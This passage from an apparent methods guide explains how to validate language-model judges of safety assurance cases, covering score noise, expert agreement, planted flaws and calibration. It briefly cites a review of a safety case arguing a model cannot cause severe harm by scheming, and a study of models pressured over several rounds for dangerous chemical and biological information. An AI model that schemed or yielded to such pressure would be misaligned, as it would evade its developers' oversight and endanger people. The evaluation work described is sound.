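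3. Score each case five times on each criterion, then look at the standard deviation. If it's around 0.7, a decision that depends on half a point needs about ten runs. If it's around 0.2, three runs are enough.
4. Give the same cases and prompt to at least two judges from other companies.
5. Save every score and review, including fractional scores and answers that the software couldn't read.
6. Keep the cases as a fixed set and score them again whenever the model changes. If the provider can change the model without notice, repeat this on a schedule. Run the old and new versions side by side while both are still available.

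With four criteria and three judges, steps 3 and 4 take 1,200 runs. This needn't be expensive. Sunkavalli paid about $460 for more than 110,000 runs on essays, although a full safety case is far longer and would cost more per run.

For each judge, the report should give the average score, the typical standard deviation between runs, and how often the judge used each score. To compare judges, it should give the percentage of identical scores, both ICCs and, optionally, kappa. If there is a pass mark, it should also give how often a rerun or a different judge changed whether a case passed. The 95% intervals should come from resampling whole cases with all their runs, as Yorke did with prompts, because otherwise extra runs would be counted as extra cases.

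Some patterns in the results call for a closer look:

| Sign of trouble | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for one case differ by two points or more between runs | The model notices a serious fault only some of the time | Check the fault by hand |
| Kappa is near zero, but the ICC for consistency is high | The judges differ in severity | Compare their averages, then calibrate against experts |
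| Both ICCs are low, although the cases differ clearly in quality | The judges interpret the criterion differently | Compare their reviews and clarify the criterion |
| Both ICCs are low, and most cases get the same score | The cases are too similar, or the judge can't tell them apart | Test sound and faulty versions of the same case |
| The average moves after an upgrade, but the order stays the same | The new version is more severe or more lenient | Adjust the scores before comparing them with old ones |
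| The order changes after an upgrade by more than it does between reruns | The new version weighs faults differently | Score all the cases again |
| Nearly every case gets the same score after an upgrade | The new version no longer tells cases apart | Keep the old version, or change the prompt and test again |

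## Collecting expert ratings to compare with

Checking whether a judge's scores are accurate requires comparing them with expert ratings of the same cases. Experts disagree too, and the more they disagree, the less the comparison can show.

### How far experts agree about single objections

The most detailed figures on expert disagreement come from ratings of defeaters. Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate about 170 defeaters for two assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects the machinery of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed how closely two experts agreed when they rated these defeaters.

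The experts rated how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where in the case the problem lay, and why it was a problem. A 0 meant the explanation was missing or unusable, a 1 meant it was generic, and a 2 (the best rating) meant it was specific and reasonable. These are the values of Cohen's kappa:

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control (75 defeaters) | Collider (97 defeaters) |
|---|---|---|
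| What is wrong | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it is | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it is a problem | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The kappa of −0.02 looks odd at first, because the two experts gave the same rating to 42 of the 75 defeaters. But both of them gave mostly 2s. The first expert gave one 0, 19 1s and 55 2s, and the second gave one 0, 24 1s and 50 2s. If someone had shuffled each expert's ratings at random, the expected number of matches would have been:

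(1 × 1 + 19 × 24 + 55 × 50) / 75 = 42.8

There were slightly fewer matches than expected by chance. As a share of the 75 defeaters, actual matches were 0.560 and expected matches were 0.570, so kappa is (0.560 − 0.570) / (1 − 0.570) = −0.02.

The large number of 2s doesn't fully explain the result. With the same totals for each score, the experts could have agreed on as many as 70 defeaters, which would have given a kappa of 0.84. Each expert gave only one 0, so at least 31 of their 33 disagreements were about whether an explanation was generic or specific. Showing both experts the same few examples of each kind might have prevented many of these disagreements.

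A specific objection can also be wrong. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), about 52% of the defeaters had concrete information in all three parts, but the developers of the two cases confirmed only 25% as reasonable doubts or real errors. We therefore can't use expert ratings of clarity to test whether a judge recognises sound objections.

Rohlinger's team also trained software to rate the defeaters. On one subset, the software agreed with each expert more closely than the experts agreed with each other. This comparison favours the software because the experts had disagreed about most of the defeaters in the subset. When one expert gives a 1 and the other a 2, any third rating of 1 or 2 will match one of them. A fair test of a judge has to include the cases on which the experts agree.

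### How far experts agree about whole cases

In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), Odu, Belle and colleagues had two experts rate 40 assurance cases that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had generated for four systems. The experts used a scale from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two people rank the same items, was 0.69, and the team describe this as good agreement.

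But tau doesn't measure how severely each expert rates. One expert's ratings averaged 3.13 and the other's 2.68, and the first was more severe in six of the eight combinations of model and system. If 3 were the pass mark, the average case would fail with one expert and pass with the other. Both experts were co-authors of the study. With only four systems, much of their agreement could come from one or two whose cases were clearly better or worse than the rest.

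For safety cases written by people, the closest study is a small one by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Two of the co-authors separately read three real safety cases, or the main part of them, and marked every piece of faulty reasoning they noticed:

| Safety case | Expert A | Expert B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 |
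| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Part of the difference in the first case comes from how the experts counted. The argument repeats one weak inference many times. Expert A marked it a few times and then ignored it, while expert B marked it every time. But even without that type of fault, A found ten faults and B found three, with none in common.

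Nobody appears to have planted flaws in whole assurance cases and counted how many of them experts miss. A rough estimate is possible with a method that biologists use to count fish: catch some, tag them, release them, and see how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, tried this with lists of defeaters from two language models. For two experts, the estimated number of flaws is:

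total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

For the European airspace case, the formula gives 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 flaws. The two experts together found 14, so they may have missed about six. The formula assumes that they worked independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some flaws are obvious, both experts will find them, and the true total will be higher than 20. Bloomfield called his own figures "not meaningful" and presented them only as a hint of what the method could do.

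Experts also disagree about much shorter texts. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) used 304 short arguments that three experts had rated low, medium or high on 15 qualities, such as clarity and relevance. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.40 overall. All three gave the same rating to between 17% and 45% of the arguments, depending on the quality. Students with simplified definitions reached an alpha of 0.37, so expertise made little difference to agreement.

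### What disagreement does to the comparison

Suppose a single expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.4, so 60% of their variation comes from that expert's own deviations. If the experts' deviations are independent, averaging three experts works like averaging three runs of a judge:

reliability of the average = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6/3) = 0.67

Now imagine a perfect judge, whose score for every case is exactly what an endless panel of such experts would give on average. Its scores still wouldn't correlate perfectly with the average of three experts, because that average contains the experts' remaining deviations. The highest correlation it could be expected to reach is the square root of the reliability:

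| Experts in the panel | Reliability of their average | Expected correlation for a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

A correlation of 0.6 with one expert could therefore come from a nearly perfect judge. A correlation of 0.6 with the average of three experts is less impressive, because dividing it by 0.82 gives only 0.73, an estimate of how well the judge would correlate with a panel large enough for the experts' deviations to cancel out.

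It also helps to check how well each expert predicts the others. At a reliability of 0.4, one expert's ratings would correlate with the average of two others at only about 0.48. A judge whose scores correlated with that average at 0.55 would predict the two experts better than the third expert does, even though 0.55 sounds poor.

Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the experts share. If all three come from the same company and have learned to trust the same flow sensor, they may all overlook its failure, and a judge that also overlooks it will appear accurate.

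### Recruiting the experts and collecting their ratings

Much of the review procedure in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) carries over to a rating study, although the reviewers didn't give the case a score. They examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or four person-months in total.

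To limit confirmation bias, the experts should come from outside the team that wrote the cases and should not have written the judge's prompt. At least one should know the type of system, and at least one should know assurance arguments well. Barrett's team combined people with experience in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, although some had never worked on a safety case.

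The experts should get the same text, criterion and scale as the judge, and the same information about whether the case is a draft. The organisers also have to define any important term that the case doesn't. DeepMind's case doesn't define "severe harm", so Barrett's team defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. If each expert chose a different threshold, their ratings could differ even if they agreed about the argument.

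The experts then train by separately rating about five practice cases, comparing their scores with the descriptions of each point on the scale, and discussing where they differ. If they can't agree on what separates a 2 from a 3, the description needs rewriting, and the judge should get the new wording too. They should also agree on how to treat a fault that occurs many times. Such a rule would have removed much of the difference between Greenwell's two experts. AgreeStat, a guide to measuring agreement between raters, recommends training before the study because a study needs fewer cases when the raters agree closely. The practice cases can't be part of the final test.

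During the study, each expert works alone and sees neither the judge's scores nor the other experts' ratings. Seeing the judge's score could anchor an expert's rating and make the judge appear more accurate than it is. Each expert should also get the cases in a different random order, so that tiredness or growing strictness doesn't always affect the same cases.

The expert lists the reasons for each score as defeaters, each with the label of the element it concerns. Two members of Barrett's team worked this way when they checked the logic of DeepMind's argument. Each took one branch, and then they criticised each other's findings. With written reasons, we can tell whether a judge and an expert who both gave a 2 objected to the same thing.

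The experts should meet to agree on a consensus score only after everyone has submitted their ratings. Discussion can correct mistakes. For example, Greenwell's experts decided that one of the three faults expert A had marked in the radioactive waste case was sound reasoning. But a confident or senior member can talk the others out of a valid objection. It's best to keep both the consensus and the original ratings, since nobody can calculate the panel's reliability from the consensus alone.

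Once the ratings are final, the organisers can usefully show the experts any objections that only the judge raised and ask whether they are valid. Some may be real flaws that the experts overlooked. In a study with eight practitioners that Viger describes, about 23% of the defeaters came only from people and about 30% only from the model. The organisers should record the experts' verdicts on these objections separately and leave the original ratings unchanged.

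### Choosing cases across the whole range

Since agreement looks poor when the cases are too similar, the set should include strong cases, weak cases and plenty in between. Companies can look in their own archives for material such as approved cases, cases that a regulator sent back and early drafts. An expert who isn't on the panel can sort them roughly into good, middling and poor, and the organisers can then pick about the same number from each group. They shouldn't use the judge's scores to sort the cases, because any that the judge misjudges could end up in the wrong group.

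Including good cases is as important as including poor ones, because without them a judge that always finds something wrong would look accurate. The radioactive waste case is a suitable example, since both of Greenwell's experts considered it the most convincing of the three.

The choice of cases can also make the task too easy. If half are excellent and half are terrible, almost any judge will separate them, but in practice the judge may have to tell a 3 from a 4. A validation study should therefore also report results for the middling cases separately.

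### Planting one flaw at a time

Pairs of sound and faulty versions, like those suggested for comparing prompts, provide some answers that don't depend on expert opinion. We know that the damaged copy is worse than the original, even if experts would argue about the exact score of either. Here are three ways to damage a completed version of the pump case:

| Flaw | Change to the copy | Score that should get worse |
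|---|---|---|
| Removed evidence | Delete the test report that supports "The flow sensor is accurate enough" | Well-formedness |
| Circular support | Support "The alarm limit is right" with "The hazard analysis is correct", and support that claim with "The alarm limit is right" | Well-formedness |
| Unsupported leap | Keep the claim that the pump is accurate at every flow rate, but replace the tests at many rates with a test at one rate | Argument criticism and defeat |

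The unsupported leap also tests validity, because it leaves the argument's structure unchanged and so shouldn't affect the well-formedness score. If that score falls as well, the judge probably isn't separating the two criteria.

Real safety cases contain good models for planted flaws. The case about flying aircraft closer together uses four statements to support the claim that there is enough direct evidence that the flight crew training design is valid. Greenwell and colleagues point out that only one of them concerns validity. The other three are merely claims that someone has specified parts of the training. Their list of 33 fallacies includes several others that are easy to plant. One is to infer that a whole system is safe because each part is safe, without considering how the parts interact. The European airspace case contains this mistake because it omits what happens as an aircraft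 passes from one region's controllers to the next.

The judge shouldn't be able to detect the damage from superficial clues. If someone deletes the evidence labelled Sn3 and leaves Sn2 and Sn4, the judge may detect only the gap in the numbering, so the remaining labels need renumbering. An expert from outside the panel should also confirm that the deleted evidence mattered, since another test report may support the same claim. A second copy with only harmless changes, such as a few reworded sentences, shows whether the judge responds to editing in general.

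Most of these copies can go only to the judge, because deciding which version is worse doesn't require a panel. Giving some to the experts is still useful for measuring how many flaws they miss. No expert should see two versions of the same case, since the difference would reveal the flaw.

The main result is how often the judge scores the damaged copy lower than the original. With 20 pairs, a judge that guessed would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time. The written reviews need checking too, because a judge can give the damaged copy a lower score for an unrelated reason. It should get credit for finding the flaw only if its review names the flaw.

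Planted flaws are usually simpler than natural ones. DeepMind's case relies on the premise that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues challenged this premise by citing the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. A reviewer can raise this objection only if they know about an event that the case doesn't mention and recognise why it matters. A judge might catch every deleted test report and still miss an objection like this.

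### Why published cases are risky

Cases printed in research papers are the easiest to obtain, but they are usually small. The largest that Yu and colleagues used has 76 elements, compared with 317 in the cruise control case and 506 in the collider case. A judge that finds a gap in a 27-element excerpt may miss the same gap in a document ten or twenty times as long.

Many published cases are also incomplete. Odu and colleagues had only partial cases because full ones are long and often confidential, and contacting developers usually didn't help. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a search of papers from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments with known defeaters. Many of the papers contained partial cases with no defeaters. The researchers ended up with only six arguments, including their own about small drones.

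A published case may also have been in the language model's training data. The paper that presents a case often discusses its weaknesses, so the model could reproduce that criticism and appear to have found the flaws itself. It might then do much worse on a company's confidential case. Odu's team accept that their cases may overlap with the training data of the two GPT models. To reduce the risk, they rewrote the templates for the cases in a formal notation that wouldn't have been in that data, but this changes only the wording, and a model could still use facts about the system from its training.

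Researchers also tend to reuse the same few examples. Odu's and Yu's experiments both include a case for the GPCA pump and one for instant messaging software. A prompt refined on these cases could work better on them than on others.

Unpublished cases from companies are a better choice, as long as the AI provider doesn't train its models on what customers send. Cases published after the model's training cutoff are another option. Bloomfield wants the field to build a shared collection for testing AI tools, with material from publications, practice and AI systems. If the whole collection were public, later models could train on it, so its maintainers would need to keep part of it secret. Published cases are still useful for training the experts and trying out the prompt.

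### How many cases

A common way to choose the number of cases is to decide how precisely we want to know the experts' agreement. Bonett (2002), in *Sample size requirements for estimating intraclass correlations with desired precision*, developed an approximate method for this. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, give the formula as:

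n = 1 + 8z²(1 − ρ)²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]² / [k(k − 1)w²]

Here n is the number of cases, k is the number of experts, ρ is the ICC we expect, and w is the full width of the confidence interval. For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With three experts, an expected ICC of 0.7 and an interval 0.3 wide (roughly 0.55 to 0.85), the calculation is:

n = 1 + 8 × 1.96² × 0.3² × 2.4² / (3 × 2 × 0.3²) = 30.5

That means 31 cases. If the experts agree less closely, they need to rate more:

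| Expected ICC | Cases for an interval 0.3 wide | Cases for an interval 0.2 wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 31 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 130 |
| 0.4 | 68 | 151 |

Planning for an ICC of 0.7 would be optimistic, given how much experts disagreed in the studies above. With three experts, the number of cases needed is highest at an ICC of about 0.25, where an interval 0.3 wide requires 74 cases. Someone who doesn't know what ICC to expect can plan for 74 cases.

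These figures are minimums, partly because the formula aims for the right width on average, so the interval will often turn out wider. For three experts, an ICC of 0.7 and a width of 0.2, Mondal's team calculate that it takes about 88 cases to have a 90% chance of an interval that narrow, compared with 67 or 68 to get that width on average. They also found that the type of interval Bonett's formula uses is unreliable in small samples. An interval based on the F-distribution, which they call the Searle method, worked well with as few as 20 cases, so it's a better choice for reporting the result.

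The formula also assumes that no expert is unusually harsh or lenient towards particular cases, as stated in the documentation for presize's *prec_icc*, a sample size calculator. If the experts differ in overall severity and the exact scores matter, *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* (Mondal, Candel and colleagues, 2025) provides suitable methods. Extra cases help less in that situation, because three experts provide only three examples of how severe experts can be.

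Adding experts reduces the number of cases needed but can increase the total number of ratings. At an expected ICC of 0.5, three experts need to rate 58 cases (174 ratings), while five need to rate 40 (200 ratings). Using five experts is still worthwhile if cases are harder to find than experts, and the average of five ratings is also more reliable than the average of three.

None of the published studies collected even 31 cases. Greenwell's team found eight publicly available safety arguments and analysed three. Splitting a large case into parts doesn't fully solve the problem, because parts by the same authors about the same system tend to share strengths and weaknesses. Copies with planted flaws don't count as new cases either.

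Experts' time is the other limit. At four person-months per case, as in the DeepMind review, 31 cases would take 124 person-months. Experts in a rating study have to do much less per case, such as applying one criterion to a case of moderate length. If each rating took half a day, three experts would need a total of about 47 working days to rate 31 cases, or 87 to rate 58.

With only ten cases, three experts and an ICC of 0.5, the interval would be about 0.75 wide, too wide to distinguish good agreement from almost none. Putting most of the effort into planted flaws would then make more sense, because they need far less expert time.

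## Calibrating the scores and reporting the result

We can measure how far a judge's scores are from expert ratings and correct any error that follows a pattern. Comparing the judge's average score with the experts' average can miss very large errors.

### A tiny offset can hide large errors

This invented example uses Yu's scale, where 1 is the best score. The expert scores are panel averages, and the judge's scores are averaged over enough runs that we can ignore noise for now.

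| Case | Experts | Judge | Judge minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 2.5 | +1.0 |
| B | 2 | 2.75 | +0.75 |
| C | 2.5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| F | 5 | 3.75 | −1.25 |

The correlation is 0.99, and the offset (the average of the last column) is only 0.08. But if we ignore the plus and minus signs, the average error is 0.67 points. The judge scores good cases too harshly and bad cases too leniently, so the errors cancel out in the offset. The experts consider Case F hopeless, but the judge gives it a middling 3.75.

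This judge squeezes its scores toward the middle. The experts' scores cover 3.5 points and the judge's only 1.25.

Squeezed scores occur in practice. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 set-ups of language-model judges with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The scale ran from 1 to 9 (best), and 7 or higher meant the answer was acceptable. The judge with the smallest offset, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers only 0.12 points too high on average. But its scores bunched near the pass mark, and its acceptance rate was 17.3 percentage points higher than the workers' 61.1%.

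Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found a more extreme case with two older models that reviewed 165 conference papers. On a scale where 10 is best, human reviewers gave clear rejects an average of 3.4 and clear accepts 6.8. When the models had only the text of the papers, they averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group.

A judge can also exaggerate differences. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge ranked pieces of code much as a human rater did, but the gap it reported between the original and improved versions was 2.8 times as large as the rater's. The comparison used only one rater and 20 pairs, so it's unclear which of the two was wrong.

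### Fitting a line, and what it costs

The simplest remedy for squeezed scores is a straight line that converts the judge's score into the score we would expect from the experts. The usual method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest total of squared errors. For the six cases, the line is:

expert = 2.77 × judge − 5.54

Case F's score rises from 3.75 to 4.85, close to the experts' 5. Over all six cases, the average error falls from 0.67 to 0.17. Subtracting the offset of 0.08 from every score instead would have left the average error at 0.67.

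However, correcting the scores with this line also amplifies their noise. If the judge's score for a case has a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, the corrected score has a standard deviation of 2.77 × 0.3 = 0.83. Scores of 3.0 and 3.3 from two runs become 2.77 and 3.60, which could easily fall on different sides of a pass mark.

The calibration line doesn't make the judge less reliable. It raises the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.83, but 0.3 is about a quarter of the judge's 1.25-point range, and 0.83 is about a quarter of the experts' 3.5-point range. The noise looked small before calibration only because the scores were close together. Averaging eight runs brings the standard deviation back to about 0.3.

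For the same reason, we should fit the line to scores from the same number of runs we plan to use later. Noise makes single-run scores more spread out, so the best line for them would have a slope of only about 2.

A linear calibration is no use if the model's scores fall in too narrow a range. In Alharbi's study, the models' scores spanned 0.2 points and the human reviewers' spanned 3.4. Stretching the models' range to match would multiply the noise by 17, even if the models had ranked the groups correctly.

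The line can also give impossible scores, such as turning a judge's score of 2 into a 0 when the scale starts at 1. We can replace the 0 with a 1, but the corrected score is a guess because the judge gave none of the six cases a 2.

### Testing the correction on other cases

The average error of 0.17 is lower than we should expect on new cases, because we fitted the line to these six. A line fitted to only two cases would pass through both points and have no error, but we would know nothing about how well it works on a third.

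A fair test uses cases that played no part in the fit. When cases are scarce, we can leave out one case, fit the line to the other five, predict the missing score, and repeat this for each case. Here are the average errors for four corrections:

| Correction | Same six cases | Each case left out in turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Subtract the offset | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Straight line | 0.17 | 0.25 |
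| Monotone curve | 0.08 | 0.48 |

A monotone curve can take any shape that never turns a worse score from the judge into a better corrected score. It is usually fitted with isotonic regression, which averages neighbouring cases whenever they are in the wrong order. Here the curve reproduces the experts' scores exactly, except for cases C and D, which both got a 3 from the judge. It fits the six cases best, but its error on the left-out cases is almost twice that of the line, because it overfits with so few cases.

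A curve is a better choice than a straight line when there are plenty of cases and the squeezing is uneven, because only a curve can stretch one end of the scale without stretching the other. For example, a judge might separate 1s, 2s and 3s well but give nearly the same score to every case that experts would rate 4 or 5.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a case with enough data for a curve. A jury of models rated diagnoses about one point more strictly than expert panels on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers fitted a monotone curve to 330 expert scores and tested it by repeatedly fitting it to four-fifths of the data and predicting the rest. The final curve had zero offset on the data it was fitted to, but this is true of any such curve, so it isn't evidence that the curve works.

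Related cases also have to stay on the same side of the split between fitting and testing. If an early draft of a pump case is used to fit the line and the final version is in the test, the test is too easy. Cases used to choose the prompt, and other versions of them, also have to stay out of the test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends refining the judge on material separate from the human-rated set.

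Correcting a judge's scores can't fix a poor ranking. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) reports that 14 of 17 correction methods gave significantly better scores than the uncorrected judge on held-out data, but the typical rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. Lyu and Thompson's corrected scores had almost no offset but explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Some of the remaining variation comes from the workers, since each answer had only one rating.

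*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* suggests that a judge isn't worth using to supplement human ratings if its squared correlation with them is below 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45). It's sensible to check this before spending time on a correction.

### A judge that ranked well and scored too high

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 commercial language models handled requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. GPT-4o-mini scored how well each model resisted several rounds of pressure (100 is safest) and how harmful its answers were when it complied (100 is most harmful).

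Three experts in chemical and biological safety then independently scored 50 of the conversations and 50 of the answers. They did not know the judge's scores or which model had produced the text. They agreed closely, with an ICC of 0.91 for resistance and 0.85 for harmfulness. The judge's rank correlation with their average score was 0.78 for resistance and 0.63 for harmfulness, but its scores were higher than theirs by 23.8 and 18.4 points, respectively.

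Subtracting those offsets wouldn't have solved the problem, because the gap depended on the material. These are the median differences between the judge and the experts, grouped by the verdict of most of the experts:

| Experts' verdict | Resistance | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

The judge raised low scores far more than high ones for both resistance and harmfulness. A low score means an unsafe conversation on the first measure and a safe answer on the second, which is how Jin and colleagues can describe the two measures as failing in opposite directions. Subtracting 23.8 points from every resistance score would leave a typical safe conversation about 20 points too low and a typical unsafe one about 22 points too high.

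Single scores were even less reliable. For resistance, the range meant to cover 95% of the differences between single scores and the experts' average ran from 28 points below to 75 points above.

The team also fitted a monotone curve to the harmfulness scores, which lowered the 12 models' averages from 69–78 to 52–56 and slightly changed their order. A monotone curve can reverse the order of two averages even though it never reverses the order of two answers, which matters to anyone who compares companies by their average score. Jin and colleagues decided to use the judge only to rank models, which seems right. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a newer one might have a smaller offset.

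### Why one correction won't fit every measure

Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human annotators on 242 customer service calls handled by AI, about half in retail and half in telecoms. Three annotators rated the calls, but the comparison uses only the first annotator's scores.

Some measures needed a similar correction in both industries, with both judges and in all three set-ups. The judges counted about twice as many times when customers had to repeat or correct themselves as the annotator did. The annotator's figure was always between 44% and 56% of the judge's, so halving the judges' figures would make the averages about right. Scores for call efficiency were fairly close without correction.

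The safety measures were very different. One was the share of irreversible actions, such as cancellations, that the AI carried out only after the customer had confirmed them:

| | Annotator | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Telecoms | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Multiplying GPT-4.1's score by about 1.36 would correct it in retail, but in telecoms this would give 0.27, far below the annotator's 0.99. The model judges were stricter about safety than the humans, since they gave lower scores and Singh and colleagues define a high score as meaning the AI behaved safely. The paper nevertheless describes the humans as stricter.

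They suggest that the judges inconsistently scored calls in which the AI passed a risky request to a human, sometimes treating this as the safe choice and sometimes as a failure to finish the job. If that's the cause, calibrating with a fitted line won't help, because similar behaviour gets different scores. The team recommend keeping human review for safety.

They also propose fitting a separate line for each measure, and consider this well supported in retail because the judges' scores correlated with the annotator's at more than 0.9. But they never fitted or tested such a line, and the correlation is weak evidence for one. It was calculated across the averages of ten different measures, so it doesn't show whether a judge can tell a good call from a bad one on any single measure. One of the ten, the number of turns needed to recover from an error, also has much larger values than the rest.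 Without it, the correlations fall to about 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.76 for GPT-5.

For assurance cases, it is safest to assume that each criterion needs its own correction and test. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and a model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities.

Narrow criteria may need much less correction. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three judges and a security expert grade reports on hacked computers against specific checkpoints, on scales of 0 to 3 and 0 to 2. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the expert's and an average error of only 0.15 points.

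### Can the judge stand in for an expert?

Even after correction, the judge's scores will differ from the experts' scores. Experts also differ from one another, so a fair test is whether the judge's errors are about as large as a single expert's.

With three experts, we can measure how far each one's score is from the average of the other two. We then measure how far the judge's score is from the same averages. The judge's extra error is its typical distance minus the experts' typical distance. We have to decide how much extra error is acceptable, for example 0.3 points, before looking at the results.

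Suppose the judge's error is 0.10 points larger on average over 30 test cases, and the standard deviation of this difference is 0.5. The 95% interval for the mean difference is then −0.09 to 0.29, which lies within ±0.3, so the judge passes.

With only ten cases and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would be −0.26 to 0.46. This includes zero, so an ordinary significance test would find no difference between the judge and the experts. But the judge's error could still be nearly half a point larger than the experts', so the result wouldn't show equivalence.

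Testing the size of the errors is important. Given enough similar cases, the squeezed judge in the six-case example would pass a test of the average score alone, because its offset is only 0.08.

Choosing the margin takes some judgment. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) suggests setting it as a fraction, such as half, of the usual variation between human raters. This bases the margin on data, but it also makes the test easier to pass when the experts disagree more. For a safety case, it's better to start from the largest error that would be harmless in practice.

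We also have to decide whether a judge can fail by agreeing with the experts too well. A full equivalence test has limits on both sides, while a non-inferiority test only checks that the judge isn't much worse. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), a model that was better than a typical human rater passed the non-inferiority test 98.4% of the time but the equivalence test only 3.0% of the time. For assurance cases, non-inferiority is usually enough, since unusually good agreement is a reason to investigate the judge but not to reject it.

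Passing a test of agreement with experts can mean very little if the experts agree poorly with each other. In a bachelor's thesis, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, Liu (2026) had four models and two trained people rate 200 speeches from the UK House of Commons. The models passed if their combined ratings agreed with the lead coder as well as the other person's did, within a margin of 0.10 fixed in advance.

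The models passed on all three qualities. For how well speakers dealt with counterarguments, the difference was 0.00 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.06). But one person gave the top rating on that quality to 47.5% of the speeches and the other to 1%. Their ratings differed too much to be a reliable standard, so Liu accepts the models as a second coder for counterarguments but not as the only one.

Liu's study also shows why the statistic, like the margin, needs to be chosen in advance. Liu had registered Cohen's weighted kappa as the main measure of agreement but switched to Gwet's AC1 because most speeches had received the same rating. There are good reasons for that choice, but it's more convincing when someone makes it before seeing the data.

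### Does the judge find planted flaws?

A judge that gives every case a 3 could pass the comparison with experts if most cases are middling, but it would fail a test with planted flaws. This test also needs a pass mark set in advance. For example, the judge might have to name at least 20 of 24 planted flaws and raise false alarms on no more than three of 24 sound copies. The second condition rules out judges that always find something wrong. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, but that test doesn't measure false alarms.

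The flaws shouldn't be too easy to find, either. In the same project, AI models caught the first set of errors so readily that the test couldn't separate good reviewers from poor ones. Making the errors harder to catch required deleting text as well as changing it, so that the reviewer had to notice something was missing.

*Tampered ML* (2026) describes a good way to check the flaws before using them. Human reviewers see the original and the damaged version of an experiment side by side and choose the sounder one. After choosing, they learn what the flaw is and rate whether it is fair and serious enough to matter.

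Here too, repeated runs don't count as extra cases. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But those runs covered only 24 flawed prediction models, with three runs each, and the three runs always agreed, so the result is 23 out of 24, with a 95% interval from 80% to 99%. The missed flaw was the subtlest of its type.

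Alharbi's two models did much worse, finding only 12.1% of 145 planted errors, or 22.2% when prompted to cross-check the paper. The tasks and models differed too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is wide enough that nobody should assume a detection rate for assurance cases without measuring it.

### How far off a single score may be

An average error describes a whole set of cases, but a developer wants to know how far off the score for one case might be. A prediction interval gives a range that should contain the experts' score for a new case with a chosen probability, usually 90% or 95%.

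For a straight line, we can calculate the interval from the scatter around the line. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a version that also allows for uncertainty about the line itself. In the six-case example, a judge's score of 3.25 corresponds to an expert score of 3.46, and the standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 2.8 to 4.1, which is wide for a judge with a correlation of 0.99. If the 3.25 came from a single run with a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval would stretch from about 1.7 to the top of the scale.

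Another method, split conformal prediction, doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies it to judges' ratings. Here is a simple version for assurance cases:

1. Fit the line to one set of cases.
2. Use it to predict the experts' scores for a second set, and list the errors from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs.
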